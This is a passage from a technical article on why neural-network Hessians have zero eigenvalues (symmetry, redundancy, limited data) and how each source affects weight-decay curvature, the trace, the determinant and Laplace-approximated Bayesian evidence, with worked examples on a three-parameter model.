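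Up to a width of about 25, or 21,185 parameters, the ranks on training and unseen images were nearly equal. More digit images would have removed few zeros from these networks, but noise inputs did remove them. In wider networks, the rank on the training images fell below the rank on unseen images, so some zeros came from the sample size. The bound from the previous section would not have predicted this, because with 6,000 images and 10 outputs it allows a rank of 60,000, nearly three times the number of parameters at width 25.

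As width increased further, the ranks on real images grew more and more slowly, while the maximum rank kept growing almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The digit images therefore did not constrain most of the added directions.

#### Noisy images and wrong labels

Adding noise to the images changed the number of data-induced zeros. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues retrained the width-30 network on images with different amounts of Gaussian noise, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. As the noise amplitude approached 1, the rank on the training images came close to its maximum. The rank on unseen images with the same amount of noise approached the maximum at lower amplitudes.

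This is consistent with a data-induced origin, but the trained parameters also differed at each noise level. Adding noise to the inputs of one fixed network would be a cleaner test. The gradual rise may depend partly on the rank threshold, since in exact arithmetic even very faint noise makes a black pixel vary.

Random labels also raised the rank. The researchers replaced up to 4,500 of the 6,000 training labels with random ones and trained each network until it fitted every label. At width 30, the ranks on real images rose as the number of random labels went from 0 to 500, then stayed roughly stable. At widths 50 and 60, the increase was clearer, especially on the training images. The Jacobian does not contain the labels, and the images stayed the same, so the labels can only have affected the rank by changing the trained parameters. The number of data-induced zeros therefore depends on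 both the inputs and the trained parameters, and cannot be calculated from the dataset alone.

### Separating zeros with weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss L, where λ is a small positive number and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The Hessian of the penalized loss is H + λI, where H is the Hessian of L and I is the identity matrix, so at fixed parameters every eigenvalue rises by λ. Weight decay also moves the minimum, and at the new minimum the directions that were null can have different eigenvalues from one another.

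Suppose L is constant along a curve through a minimum of F. Only the penalty changes along the curve, so the curvature of F depends on how quickly the squared length of the parameters grows. If the curve is a straight line, the curvature is λ. A rescaling orbit is a hyperbola that bends away from the origin, so the length grows faster and the curvature doubles to 2λ. A rotation moves the parameters along a circle around the origin, so their length stays the same and the curvature is zero.

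The identities of Kunin and colleagues give the same values. They use weight decay to model training dynamics, but combining their identities with the condition for a minimum of F also determines the curvature. At that minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so ∇L = −λθ. For a path ψ along an orbit with generator v, the rule vᵀHv = −∇L · ψ″ then becomes

vᵀ(H + λI)v = λ(‖v‖² + θ · ψ″).

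For rescaling, θ · ψ″ equals ‖v‖², so the curvature along a unit-length direction is 2λ. The generator v is also an exact eigenvector. With g = −λθ, the identity Hv = −(g_A − g_B) becomes Hv = λ(θ_A − θ_B) = λv, and the penalty adds another λ, for a total eigenvalue of 2λ.

| Direction at a minimum of F | Curvature of L | Curvature of F |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of a ReLU or linear unit | λ | 2λ |
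| Hyperbolic rotation between linear layers | λ | 2λ |
| Softmax shift of the logits | 0 | λ |
| Weight whose input is always zero | 0 | λ |
| Rotation between linear layers | −λ | 0 |
| Splitting a duplicated ReLU unit | −λ | 0 |

The three-parameter model provides a check. With the single input (1,0), label 2 and λ = 0.1, the minimum has a = b1 = √1.9 and b2 = 0, so the output is 1.9 and the error is −0.1. For a and b1, the Hessian of L has rows (1.9,1.8) and (1.8,1.9), with eigenvalues 3.7 and 0.1. Weight decay adds λ = 0.1 to each eigenvalue, giving 3.8 and 0.2 for a and b1, and 0.1 for b2, whose input is zero. The two directions that had eigenvalue zero without weight decay now have eigenvalues 2λ and λ.

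Adding the input (0,1) with label 0 and retraining raises the curvature along b2 from 0.1 to 1.0 but leaves the curvature along the rescaling direction at exactly 2λ = 0.2. The curvature along the direction that the first input already constrained is now 1.8.

### Directions that weight decay cannot separate

Zero curvature does not prove that a direction comes from a symmetry. Suppose a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a is split into two units, one with weights √γ·w and √γ·a and the other with weights √(1 − γ)·w and √(1 − γ)·a. Together, the two units compute the same function as the original for every γ between 0 and 1. Their total squared length is also constant, because the factors γ and 1 − γ add up to 1. Changing γ therefore affects neither the loss nor the penalty on squared length, so the direction remains null even though it comes from redundancy.

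A curvature of λ is ambiguous too, because softmax shifts, unused weights, and transfers of outgoing weight between two identical tanh units all have it. The known softmax generators identify the shifts, and the Jacobian on other inputs identifies the unused weights.

Many data-induced directions match none of the values in the table. Weight decay leaves some error at the minimum, so the residual term of the Hessian is generally nonzero and can shift a null direction of G by an amount that depends on the network and the data. Some data-induced directions may therefore fall near 2λ by coincidence. Retraining with a different λ and checking the factor of 2 again reduces the risk of mistaking them for symmetry directions. Multiplying the Hessian by the rescaling generators confirms which eigenvectors belong to the symmetry.

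Weight decay can also change the network enough to alter the counts. If it shrinks all the weights and the bias of a hidden unit to zero, that unit no longer has a rescaling generator. For weights followed by batch normalization, the penalized loss has no minimum. The unpenalized loss does not depend on the scale of these weights, so shrinking them always reduces the penalty, and they move towards zero, where the normalization is undefined.

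The expected eigenvalues also depend on the convention for λ. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) reports that weight decay shifts all the eigenvalues by 2λ, moving their main concentration from zero to 2λ. This matches a penalty of λ‖θ‖², without the factor ½. Under that convention, rescaling directions would have eigenvalues of 4λ at an exact minimum, and unused weights eigenvalues of 2λ.

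Common training software may not minimize F. Many training runs exempt biases from weight decay, which lowers the curvature along any rescaling generator that includes a bias. AdamW applies weight decay separately from its adaptive gradient step, so the decay and the gradient step balance at a different point from the minimum of F. The values in the table then no longer apply.

### Stopping short of the minimum

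The rank test works at any parameter setting, but the weight-decay test requires the gradient of F to be very small. If a gradient r remains, the measured curvature along a rescaling generator v can differ from 2λ by as much as ‖r‖/‖v‖, so ‖r‖ must be much smaller than λ‖v‖. This requirement is strict when λ is 10⁻⁴, the value Kunin and colleagues used to train VGG-16.

In the three-parameter model with the single input (1,0), λ = 0.001 and a = b1, an error of half a percent in the output is enough to invalidate the test. At the minimum, the output is 1.999 and the rescaling eigenvalue is 0.002. If training stops with the output 0.01 too low, the eigenvalue is 0.012, six times the correct value. If the output is 0.01 too high, the eigenvalue is −0.008.

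Rescaling symmetry gives a simple check for this problem. At a minimum of F, the gradient of the penalty must be perpendicular to every rescaling generator, since the gradient of L already is. For each hidden ReLU unit, the squared length of the incoming weights and bias must therefore equal that of the outgoing weights. If they differ, training has not reached a minimum. They can also be equal away from a minimum, as the example with a = b1 shows, so the gradient itself still needs checking.

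Gradient descent on small batches usually keeps fluctuating around a minimum, so the last stage of training should use the whole dataset. Double precision is also advisable, because if the largest eigenvalue is 100, single-precision rounding can shift the small ones by about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of λ when λ is 10⁻⁴.

### Curvature that automatic differentiation misses

Automatic differentiation can return zero curvature for a ReLU network where the expected loss is curved. Arjevani's one-dimensional example is the average of ReLU(x − w), as a function of w, when x follows a standard normal distribution. For each x, ReLU(x − w) is two straight lines joined at w = x. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the join, so automatic differentiation returns zero for almost every sample, and averaging more samples does not change the result.

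The true average is a smooth curve. Its first derivative is minus the probability that x exceeds w, and its second derivative is the normal density at w, which is about 0.399 at w = 0. With N samples, the average consists of straight pieces whose slope increases by 1/N at each sampled x. All the curvature is in these changes of slope, which automatic differentiation skips. As N grows, the changes become smaller and closer together, and the average approaches the smooth curve.

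The part of the second derivative that automatic differentiation misses belongs to the residual term. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x − w), every label is ReLU(x) + 1, and w = 0. The error is then −1 on every input. For squared loss, automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of 0.5, the probability that the unit is active. It misses the contribution from the changes of slope, which is −0.399, so the true second derivative of the expected loss is about 0.101. If the network fitted the labels exactly, the error would be zero and automatic differentiation would miss nothing.

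The Jacobian ranks avoid this problem because they use only first derivatives. On a finite training set, automatic differentiation gives the correct Hessian of the training loss wherever no unit is exactly at its threshold, and the weight-decay identities hold for that Hessian. However, the quadratic approximation of the loss built from it may be accurate only for steps too small to switch any unit on or off, and more data does not necessarily bring the Hessian closer to that of the expected loss.

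Arjevani checked the missing terms with finite differences, which compare the loss at nearby parameter settings. The step has to be large enough to cross many changes in slope. In the one-dimensional example with 10,000 samples, a step of 0.1 on either side of w = 0 crosses about 800 slope changes and gives a second derivative of 0.40, with a sampling error of about 0.02. A much smaller step might cross none, and the estimate would then be zero, as it is with automatic differentiation.

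## What each source does to the trace

Zero eigenvalues add nothing to the trace, so the trace cannot show how many there are. Eigenvalues of 4.5, 0 and 0 give the same trace as 2.5, 2 and 0. The rank would give the count, but *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked both quantities during training and found that the rank took more computation to estimate and depended more on the method's settings. Symmetry, redundancy and missing data affect the nonzero eigenvalues in different ways, so the source of the zeros still matters to the trace.

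### The trace along an orbit

Take the three-parameter model with the inputs (1,0), labelled 2, and (0,1), labelled 0. Every setting with b1 = 2/a and b2 = 0 fits both labels exactly and computes the same function, 2·x1. The Jacobian rows are (2/a, a, 0) and (0, 0, a), so the trace is

½(4/a² + 2a²) = 2/a² + a².

| a | Nonzero eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3 |
| 1.19 | 2.12 and 0.71 | 2.83 |
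| 1.41 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 and 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.13 and 8 | 16.13 |

The trace reaches its minimum of 2√2, or about 2.83, where a⁴ = 2. The largest eigenvalue reaches its minimum where a = b1 = √2, so that the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. The two minima are at different points because raising a increases the curvature along both b1 and b2, and the trace includes both. Weak weight decay leads to the point with equal lengths, so it does not minimize the trace.

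The trace grows without limit at both ends of the orbit. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of symmetries, including all rescalings, leads to arbitrarily large traces in this way.

Other symmetries preserve the trace. If a symmetry multiplies the parameters by a matrix A, the Hessians at the two settings satisfy H(θ) = AᵀH(Aθ)A. Rotations and reorderings of the parameters therefore preserve every eigenvalue. A softmax shift adds a constant vector to the parameters, so the Hessian does not change. Dong and Cheng compared settings of a small network that computed the same function to machine precision. Reordering the units left the Hessian's spectrum almost unchanged, while rescaling them visibly altered it.

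With batch normalization, the trace has no minimum along the orbit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c divides their curvature by c², so their contribution to the trace approaches zero as the weights grow. In the earlier example L = ½(w2/w1)², the trace at the minimum (w1, 0) is 1/w1².

### Comparing networks at the minimum

Two training runs can learn the same function and report traces of 3 and 16. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, proposed comparing networks at the smallest trace that rescaling whole layers can reach. For a network with D layers and no biases, multiplying layer d by α_d divides its part of the trace, T_d, by α_d². The factors α_d must multiply to 1 to preserve the function, and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives the minimum:

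D · (T_1 · T_2 · … · T_D)^(1/D).

In the three-parameter model, the two layers have traces 2/a² and a². Their product is 2 for every a, so the formula gives 2√2 from any point on the orbit without searching over a.

This minimum depends on the function, the architecture, the data and the chosen symmetry group, but not on where along the orbit training stopped. For example, suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU units, one with trace 1 from its incoming weights and 4 from its outgoing weights, and the other with 4 and 1. Rescaling whole layers cannot bring the total trace below 2√(5 · 5) = 10, but rescaling each unit separately can reduce it to 4 + 4 = 8.

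*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) instead adjusts the Hessian for the size of the parameters. One such adjustment multiplies each diagonal entry by the square of its parameter. The three-parameter model's adjusted trace is then 4 everywhere on the orbit, but it leaves out the curvature along b2 because b2 is zero.

Training does not necessarily end at the minimum trace. Xu and colleagues analysed linear networks trained with noisy labels by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch. In their theory, SGD settles where the gradient fluctuates least between batches. This point has the smallest trace if the noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs, but otherwise the trace can be much larger. The three-parameter model meets these conditions because it has only one output, so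 the theory predicts a trace of 2√2.

SGD can also move the trace and the largest eigenvalue in opposite directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, studied linear networks that compress and then reconstruct their inputs. With two uncorrelated inputs of variances 4 and 1 and a single hidden unit, the trace at the best reconstruction is 5s + 8/s and the largest eigenvalue is 4(s + 1/s), where s is the squared length of the outgoing weights. SGD slowly increases s without changing the function. As s rises from 1 to 1.26, the trace falls from 13 to 12.65 while the largest eigenvalue rises from 8 to 8.22. Beyond that point both rise, until the curvature is so high that further growth would make training unstable.

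Different optimizers can therefore produce different curvatures for the same function. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives this as a reason not to compare optimizers by the raw largest eigenvalue, and the same objection applies to the raw trace.

### Why a small sample leaves the trace unbiased

For squared loss and one output, the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix G is an average over the training examples:

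tr G = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖².

If we fix the parameters first and then draw the examples from some distribution, each ‖Jᵢ‖² has the same expected value, and so does their average, whatever N is. The sample trace is therefore unbiased even if having too few examples creates thousands of null directions.

This can happen in the three-parameter model at (2,1,0) when the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely but we draw only one of them.

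| Inputs used | Curvature along (1,2,0) | Curvature along b2 | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of these two draws | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Whole distribution | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Each draw misses the curvature in one direction and doubles it in the other. These errors cancel on average in the trace and along any fixed direction, but not in the largest eigenvalue, because its direction depends on the sample and tends to be one where the sample overstates the curvature. A small sample therefore biases the largest eigenvalue upward and the rank downward.

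Removing a data-induced zero can lower the trace. Adding (0,1) to a training set that contains only (1,0) raises the rank from 1 to 2, but the trace falls from 5 to 4.5 because the new example has a smaller Jacobian row. If the loss were a sum over examples instead of an average, the trace would rise from 5 to 9.

In large networks, researchers usually estimate the trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over random vectors v. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) used 100 vectors with entries of 1 or −1. This estimate is also unbiased, but only for the trace of the given Hessian, so using more vectors does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of data.

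### Why trained parameters are different

The argument fails when the parameters depend on the examples, as they do after training. Suppose the three-parameter model starts at (√3, 0, 0) and trains by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on one of the two examples, chosen at random. If it trains on (1,0), labelled 2, it ends at (2,1,0), where the training trace is 5 and the trace over both inputs is 4.5. If it trains on (0,1), labelled 0, it already fits the example, so its parameters don't change and both traces are 3. Averaged over the two choices, the training trace is 4 and the trace over both inputs is 3.75, so the training trace is biased upward by 0.25.

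In classifiers, the bias can go the other way. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This factor is about 0.001 for a training example with p = 0.999 but 0.21 for a new example with p = 0.7. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that the trace should shrink for this kind of reason as the training loss approaches zero, and that weight decay should raise it by keeping the weights small. When he trained logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, on handwritten digits, raising the weight-decay coefficient from 0 to 0.0005 increased the trace from about 104 to 134.

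Computing the trace on held-out examples restores the argument, because the parameters do not depend on those examples. Computing it on the training examples requires a stronger guarantee that the sample Hessian is close to the expected Hessian at every parameter setting training might reach. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves such a guarantee throughout a ball of parameter settings for data drawn from Gaussian clusters. The guarantee requires at least about d log d examples, where d is the input dimension.

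### When the residual term changes the trace

The residual term adds to the trace only through second derivatives of the output with respect to a single parameter. In a linear or ReLU network these are zero, as long as no unit is exactly at its threshold. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) explains that if a layer's input is fixed, its output before the activation is linear in its own weights. Each layer's diagonal block is therefore the same in H and G, so H and G have the same trace even when errors remain.

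The residual term can still change individual eigenvalues. In the earlier example, when the label changed from 2 to 2.1, the largest eigenvalue fell from 5 to about 4.92, but the trace stayed at 5. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) proves that the residual term shifts the largest eigenvalue by at most the average product of the error's size and the input's length. In this example, that limit is 0.1 and the shift is about 0.08.

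With smooth activations, the residual term can dominate the trace. In the earlier model sin(a·b·x), G is zero at the critical point, so the trace of H comes entirely from the residual term. It is about 3.47 with label 2 and −3.47 with label 0. At fixed parameters, the trace of H is also an average over examples, so it is still an unbiased estimate of its expected value.

When a ReLU network still has errors, automatic differentiation omits the curvature that comes from units switching on or off. The trace it gives can therefore differ from the trace of the expected loss's Hessian, no matter how many examples are used.

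*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the Hessian of a language model with the Fisher matrix, which requires only first derivatives, so the trace is practical to estimate with about 100 million trainable parameters. The replacement is exact if the model's predicted probabilities match the true probabilities of the next token in every context, because the residual term then averages to zero. A model that has memorized its training examples may not meet this condition.

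### Splitting a unit

Redundancy can change the trace because a network can compute the same function with one unit or with several copies of it. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of splitting a unit evenly into m copies, each of which keeps the incoming weights and receives 1/m of the outgoing weights. Let P be the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for the original incoming weights, Q the sum for the outgoing weights, and R the sum for all other parameters.

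Each copy's outgoing weights have the same effect on the output as the original ones, so together the copies contribute mQ. A change to one copy's incoming weights has only 1/m of the original effect. Its curvature is therefore P/m², and the m copies contribute P/m. The new trace is

R + mQ + P/m.

This is lower than the original trace if m is between 1 and P/Q. If m is treated as continuous, the minimum is at m = √(P/Q). Uneven splits give a higher trace for the same m.

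Splitting can also raise the trace. The two identical tanh units in the earlier example, each with outgoing weight 1, are an even split of one unit with outgoing weight 2. On the same four inputs, the single unit has P = 0.42 and Q = 0.64, so the split raises the trace from 1.06 to 1.48. If the single unit's outgoing weight were 6, P would be 3.82 and the split would lower the trace from 4.46 to 3.18. Neither split changes the product of the nonzero eigenvalues.

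The trace formula assumes an exact fit, or more generally that H equals G. Preserving the product also requires that the original Hessian has no zero eigenvalues and that the unit has as many incoming as outgoing parameters. A ReLU network normally fails the first condition because its rescaling symmetry produces zero eigenvalues. The linear unit of the three-parameter model fails both. Splitting it in two at (2,1,0), with both training inputs, lowers the trace from 4.5 to 3 and the product from 5 to 2.

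For linear and ReLU units, splitting a unit evenly into m copies has the same effect on the nonzero eigenvalues as multiplying the original unit's incoming weights by √m and dividing its outgoing weights by √m. In the three-parameter model, splitting the unit in two at a = 2 gives the same nonzero eigenvalues, 2 and 1, as moving along the orbit to a = √2. Splitting therefore cannot reduce the trace below the orbit's minimum of 2√2. A tanh unit has no rescaling symmetry, so splitting it can reach traces that the original unit could not.

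Sareen and colleagues tested the formulas by training a network with three hidden units to reproduce one with two. They chose a smooth activation for which every exact solution comes from duplicating units, reordering them or adding units that cancel. The trace and the product of the nonzero eigenvalues matched the predictions to within 0.03%. They also trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers of different widths, and computed up to 100 positive eigenvalues for each network. In wider networks, the largest eigenvalue was smaller and the computed positive eigenvalues were less spread out. These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of splitting, because training a wider network can also change its function and the balance between its layers.

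### The trace per parameter

The mean eigenvalue is the trace divided by the number of parameters, so it falls whenever a new parameter adds only a zero eigenvalue. With both training inputs, the three-parameter model at (2,1,0) has a mean eigenvalue of 4.5/3 = 1.5. Adding 1,000 inputs that are always zero, each with its own weight, lowers the mean to about 0.0045. The predictions on the training data, the trace and the largest eigenvalue stay the same.

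Granziol's logistic regression had 7,850 parameters. Without weight decay, its Hessian had a mean eigenvalue of 0.0132 and a largest eigenvalue of 12.26. Softmax shifts account for 785 of the zero eigenvalues, one for each of the 784 pixels and one for the biases. Leaving out only these 785 would raise the mean to 0.0147.

Sareen and colleagues instead divide the trace by the number of positive eigenvalues. This removes the effect of unused parameters, but it requires a threshold for deciding which eigenvalues are zero, and a small sample biases the result. At (2,1,0), the ratio is 2.25 with both training inputs, but 5 or 4 with only one, depending on which is used. The trace from one input is correct on average, but the ratio is too high because one input gives only one positive eigenvalue, while the full distribution gives two.

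Xu and colleagues use the mean eigenvalue as a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue and the trace as an upper bound, which is valid when no eigenvalue is negative. For the three-parameter model with both inputs, the bounds are 1.5 and 4.5, and the largest eigenvalue is 2.5. Adding the 1,000 unused weights reduces the lower bound to 0.0045, which gives almost no information about the largest eigenvalue.

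## What each source does to the determinant and to Bayesian evidence

A single zero eigenvalue, whatever its source, makes the determinant of the Hessian H zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Researchers use the determinant to measure the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss rises by at most ε. If a network has M parameters and no zero eigenvalues, this volume is proportional to ε^(M/2)/√(det H), as Hitchcock and Hoogland explain. With one zero eigenvalue, the formula gives an infinite volume for every ε. The usual fixes are to leave the zeros out of the product of eigenvalues or to add a small constant to every eigenvalue.

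### Leaving out the zeros

The pseudo-determinant is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. For the three-parameter model with both training inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues on the orbit are ½(4/a² + a²) and ½a², so the pseudo-determinant is

1 + a⁴/4.

It is 1.25 at a = 1 and 2 at a = √2, although the function is the same and the trace is 3 at both settings. It grows without limit as a increases and approaches 1, without reaching it, as a shrinks to zero. Unlike the trace, it has no minimum on this orbit at which to compare two networks.

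The pseudo-determinant changes for two reasons. Multiplying a by c and dividing b1 and b2 by c scales volumes in parameter space by D = 1/c, and it also changes the length of the generator v, the direction whose eigenvalue the pseudo-determinant leaves out. Together, these effects multiply the pseudo-determinant by the ratio of the new ‖v‖² to the old one, divided by D². Going from a = 1 to a = √2 lowers ‖v‖² from 5 to 4 and makes D² equal to ½, so the pseudo-determinant grows by a factor of (4/5)/(1/2) = 1.6, from 1.25 to 2.

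In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) solve the related problem that the determinant also changes when the same parameters are described in new coordinates. They multiply the Hessian by the inverse of a metric, a matrix that defines lengths in parameter space, and prove that the eigenvalues of the product stay the same if the metric changes along with the coordinates. They leave symmetries to future work. Moving along an orbit changes the parameters within the same coordinate system, so the pseudo-determinant still varies if the metric is the ordinary one, the identity matrix.

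A metric that rescaling leaves unchanged would remove the variation. In the three-parameter model, one such metric measures steps in a relative to the size of a, and steps in b1 and b2 relative to the length of (b1, b2). The nonzero eigenvalues are then 4 and 2 everywhere on the orbit, so their product is 8. But the product depends on the metric, and doubling all squared lengths would reduce it to 2.

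Data-induced zeros cause a different problem. With the inputs (1,s) and (1,−s), both labelled 2, the eigenvalues at (2,1,0) are 5, 4s² and 0.

| s | Pseudo-determinant |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | 5 |

As s shrinks, the pseudo-determinant approaches zero, but at s = 0 the second eigenvalue drops out of the product and the pseudo-determinant jumps to 5. Holbrook (2018), in *Differentiating the pseudo determinant*, points out that such jumps can occur wherever the rank changes. In a measured spectrum, moving the numerical threshold past one eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ changes the natural logarithm of the pseudo-determinant by 13.8.

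### Adding a constant

Adding δ to every eigenvalue removes the jump. For a matrix with k zero eigenvalues, Holbrook proves that det(H + δI)/δᵏ approaches the pseudo-determinant as δ goes to zero. For small δ, therefore,

log det(H + δI) ≈ log(pseudo-determinant) + k·log δ.

At (2,1,0), the pseudo-determinant is 5 with the single input (1,0) and also 5 with both inputs, since 2.5 · 2 = 5. But the two cases have different numbers of zero eigenvalues, so the determinants computed with δ differ by a factor of about 1/δ. That factor is 100 for δ = 0.01 and 10,000 for δ = 0.0001, and the Hessian provides no basis for choosing between these values of δ.

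In a large network, the number of zero eigenvalues can affect the log-determinant more than the values of the nonzero ones. With 10,000 training examples, G for Kühn and Rosenow's classifier would have at least 320,880 zero eigenvalues. Reducing δ by a factor of ten would then lower the log-determinant by at least 739,000, regardless of the nonzero eigenvalues.

Dividing by δᴹ as well gives the product of the factors 1 + λ/δ, so each zero eigenvalue contributes a factor of 1. Bayesian evidence leads to this same ratio and gives δ a meaning.

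### Bayesian evidence as a penalty

The evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability that a model gives to the observed labels when one averages over all its parameter settings. The average uses a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before training. Suppose there are n training examples and each label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The probability of the labels is then proportional to exp(−nL(θ)). A common prior makes each parameter an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/δ, so δ is the prior's precision. Up to a constant factor, the evidence is

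Z = (δ/2π)^(M/2) ∫ exp(−nL(θ) − ½δ‖θ‖²) dθ.

The integral is usually intractable, so the Laplace approximation replaces the exponent with its second-order expansion around its maximum, θ*. The same θ* minimizes the loss with weight decay if the coefficient λ from the earlier sections on weight decay is set to δ/n.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the expanded exponent is −½(nλ + δ)t², and integrating it over t gives √(2π/(nλ + δ)). The prior supplies a factor √(δ/2π) for each direction. Their product is 1/√(1 + nλ/δ), the width the data leave divided by the width the prior allowed. Multiplying over all directions and taking logarithms gives

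−log Z ≈ nL(θ*) + ½δ‖θ*‖² + ½ Σ log(1 + nλᵢ/δ).

The last sum is the penalty for having to tune the parameters. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) describes the corresponding factor as the fraction of the prior parameter space consistent with the data. A null direction contributes ½ log 1 = 0 whatever its source, because the data rule out none of the prior's range along it. Unlike the pseudo-determinant, the penalty does not jump when an eigenvalue reaches zero.

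For the three-parameter model, the prior favours the point a = b1 = √2. The penalties below use the eigenvalues of G at that point, with δ = 1.

| Training inputs | Nonzero eigenvalues | Penalty, n = 100 | Penalty, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only (1,0) | 4 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| (1,0) and (0,1), equally often | 2 and 1 | 4.96 | 9.56 |

Using 100 times as much data adds about ½ log 100 = 2.30 for each nonzero eigenvalue. The rescaling direction adds nothing in either row, and the b2 direction adds nothing in the first row.

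In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) use this approximation to choose architectures and prior precisions from the training data alone. They replace H with G and avoid damping, a constant that optimizers often add for numerical stability, because it would distort the evidence. The constant in the determinant must therefore be the prior precision.

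#### Cheaper approximations charge for some zeros

Practical methods rarely use the whole of G and often keep only its diagonal entries or the blocks that belong to single layers. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2023) prove in *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* that such block-diagonal approximations can lower the estimated evidence but never raise it. The extra penalty can fall on directions that should have none.

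With only the input (1,0) and a = b1 = √2, the block of G for a and b1 has 2 in every entry, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. Without the off-diagonal entries, both eigenvalues are 2, and the rescaling direction adds as much to the penalty as a direction that the data constrain. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1, the penalty rises from 5.30 to 9.90.

The source of a zero eigenvalue determines which approximations of the Hessian preserve it. A rescaling direction involves weights in two layers, so both the layer-by-layer and the diagonal approximations lose its zero. A softmax shift involves only weights in the last layer, so the layer-by-layer approximation preserves its zero but the diagonal one does not. Both approximations preserve the zero from a weight whose input is always zero.

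### How the penalty grows with more data

More data distinguishes the sources of zero eigenvalues. Suppose one input in a thousand is (0,1) and the rest are (1,0). With 100 examples, there is a 90% chance that (0,1) never appears, in which case b2 has no penalty. With 100,000 examples, it appears about 100 times. At a = √2 and δ = 1, each appearance adds a² = 2 to the curvature of the summed loss, so the penalty for b2 is ½ log(1 + 200) = 2.65. The penalty then grows like ½ log n, as for any other constrained parameter.

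If x2 is zero in every input the distribution can produce, b2 never incurs an Occam penalty, and neither does a rescaling direction. We cannot distinguish these two cases from the evidence, because it depends only on how well the model fits data like those it was trained on, and moving along either direction does not change that fit.

A null direction can still pay if the loss rises along it at a higher order. Suppose that the loss rises as c·t⁴ along a direction and that no curve of constant loss is tangent to it. For large n, the direction contributes the integral

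∫ exp(−nc·t⁴) dt.

Substituting s = (nc)^(1/4)·t turns this integral into (nc)^(−1/4) ∫ exp(−s⁴) ds, or about 1.81·(nc)^(−1/4). Its negative logarithm grows like ¼ log n, half as fast as for a quadratic direction. The Laplace formula omits this ¼ log n term because the eigenvalue is zero.

The condition about curves matters because the loss also rises as the fourth power along a straight line in the rescaling direction at (2,1,0). That direction still adds no penalty that grows with n, because the integral includes the curve a·b1 = 2, where the loss stays at zero.

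| Source of the null direction | Growth of its penalty |
|---|---|
| Sample size | ½ log n, once inputs that depend on it appear |
| Input distribution, level direction | none |
| Symmetry | none |
| Redundancy, level direction | none |
| Redundancy, isolated fourth-power direction | ¼ log n |

Along a direction that the input distribution leaves null, the minimum can also be isolated, with the loss rising as the fourth power of distance. This happens in the earlier model sin(a·b·x) at an exact fit when 1 is the only possible input and its label is 1. The data-induced direction then lowers the log evidence by ¼ log n.

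Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the growth of −log Z for a broad class of models without assuming that the Hessian is invertible. The leading term beyond the loss itself is ℓ·log n, where ℓ is the learning coefficient. At an ordinary minimum, ℓ is M/2, which gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the general formula as a far-reaching generalization of the Laplace approximation. The general definition in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives ½ for an isolated quadratic direction and ¼ for an isolated fourth-power one. The two identical tanh units in the earlier example have two quadratic directions, one level direction and one fourth-power direction, so locally ℓ is ½ + ½ + 0 + ¼ = 1.25, whereas BIC would use 2. Where sets of best-fitting parameters cross, a smaller correction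 in log log n can appear. For example, f(x) = a·b·x fits the label 0 along both a = 0 and b = 0, and −log Z grows like ½ log n − log log n. The theory defines ℓ through the expected loss, so a sample-size zero never lowers it.

In Kühn and Rosenow's classifier without ReLUs, at a typical setting and with inputs that vary in every direction, only 27,648 independent quantities each add ½ log n to the penalty. BIC would add ½ log n for each of the 410,880 parameters, overstating the penalty's growth almost fifteenfold.

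### Gaussians on curved orbits

The Laplace approximation also describes the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data, as a Gaussian centred at θ* with covariance (nG + δI)⁻¹. Along a null direction of G, its variance is 1/δ, the same as the prior's, however many examples there are. If the null direction comes from a rescaling symmetry, the Gaussian spreads along a straight line rather than along the curved rescaling orbit.

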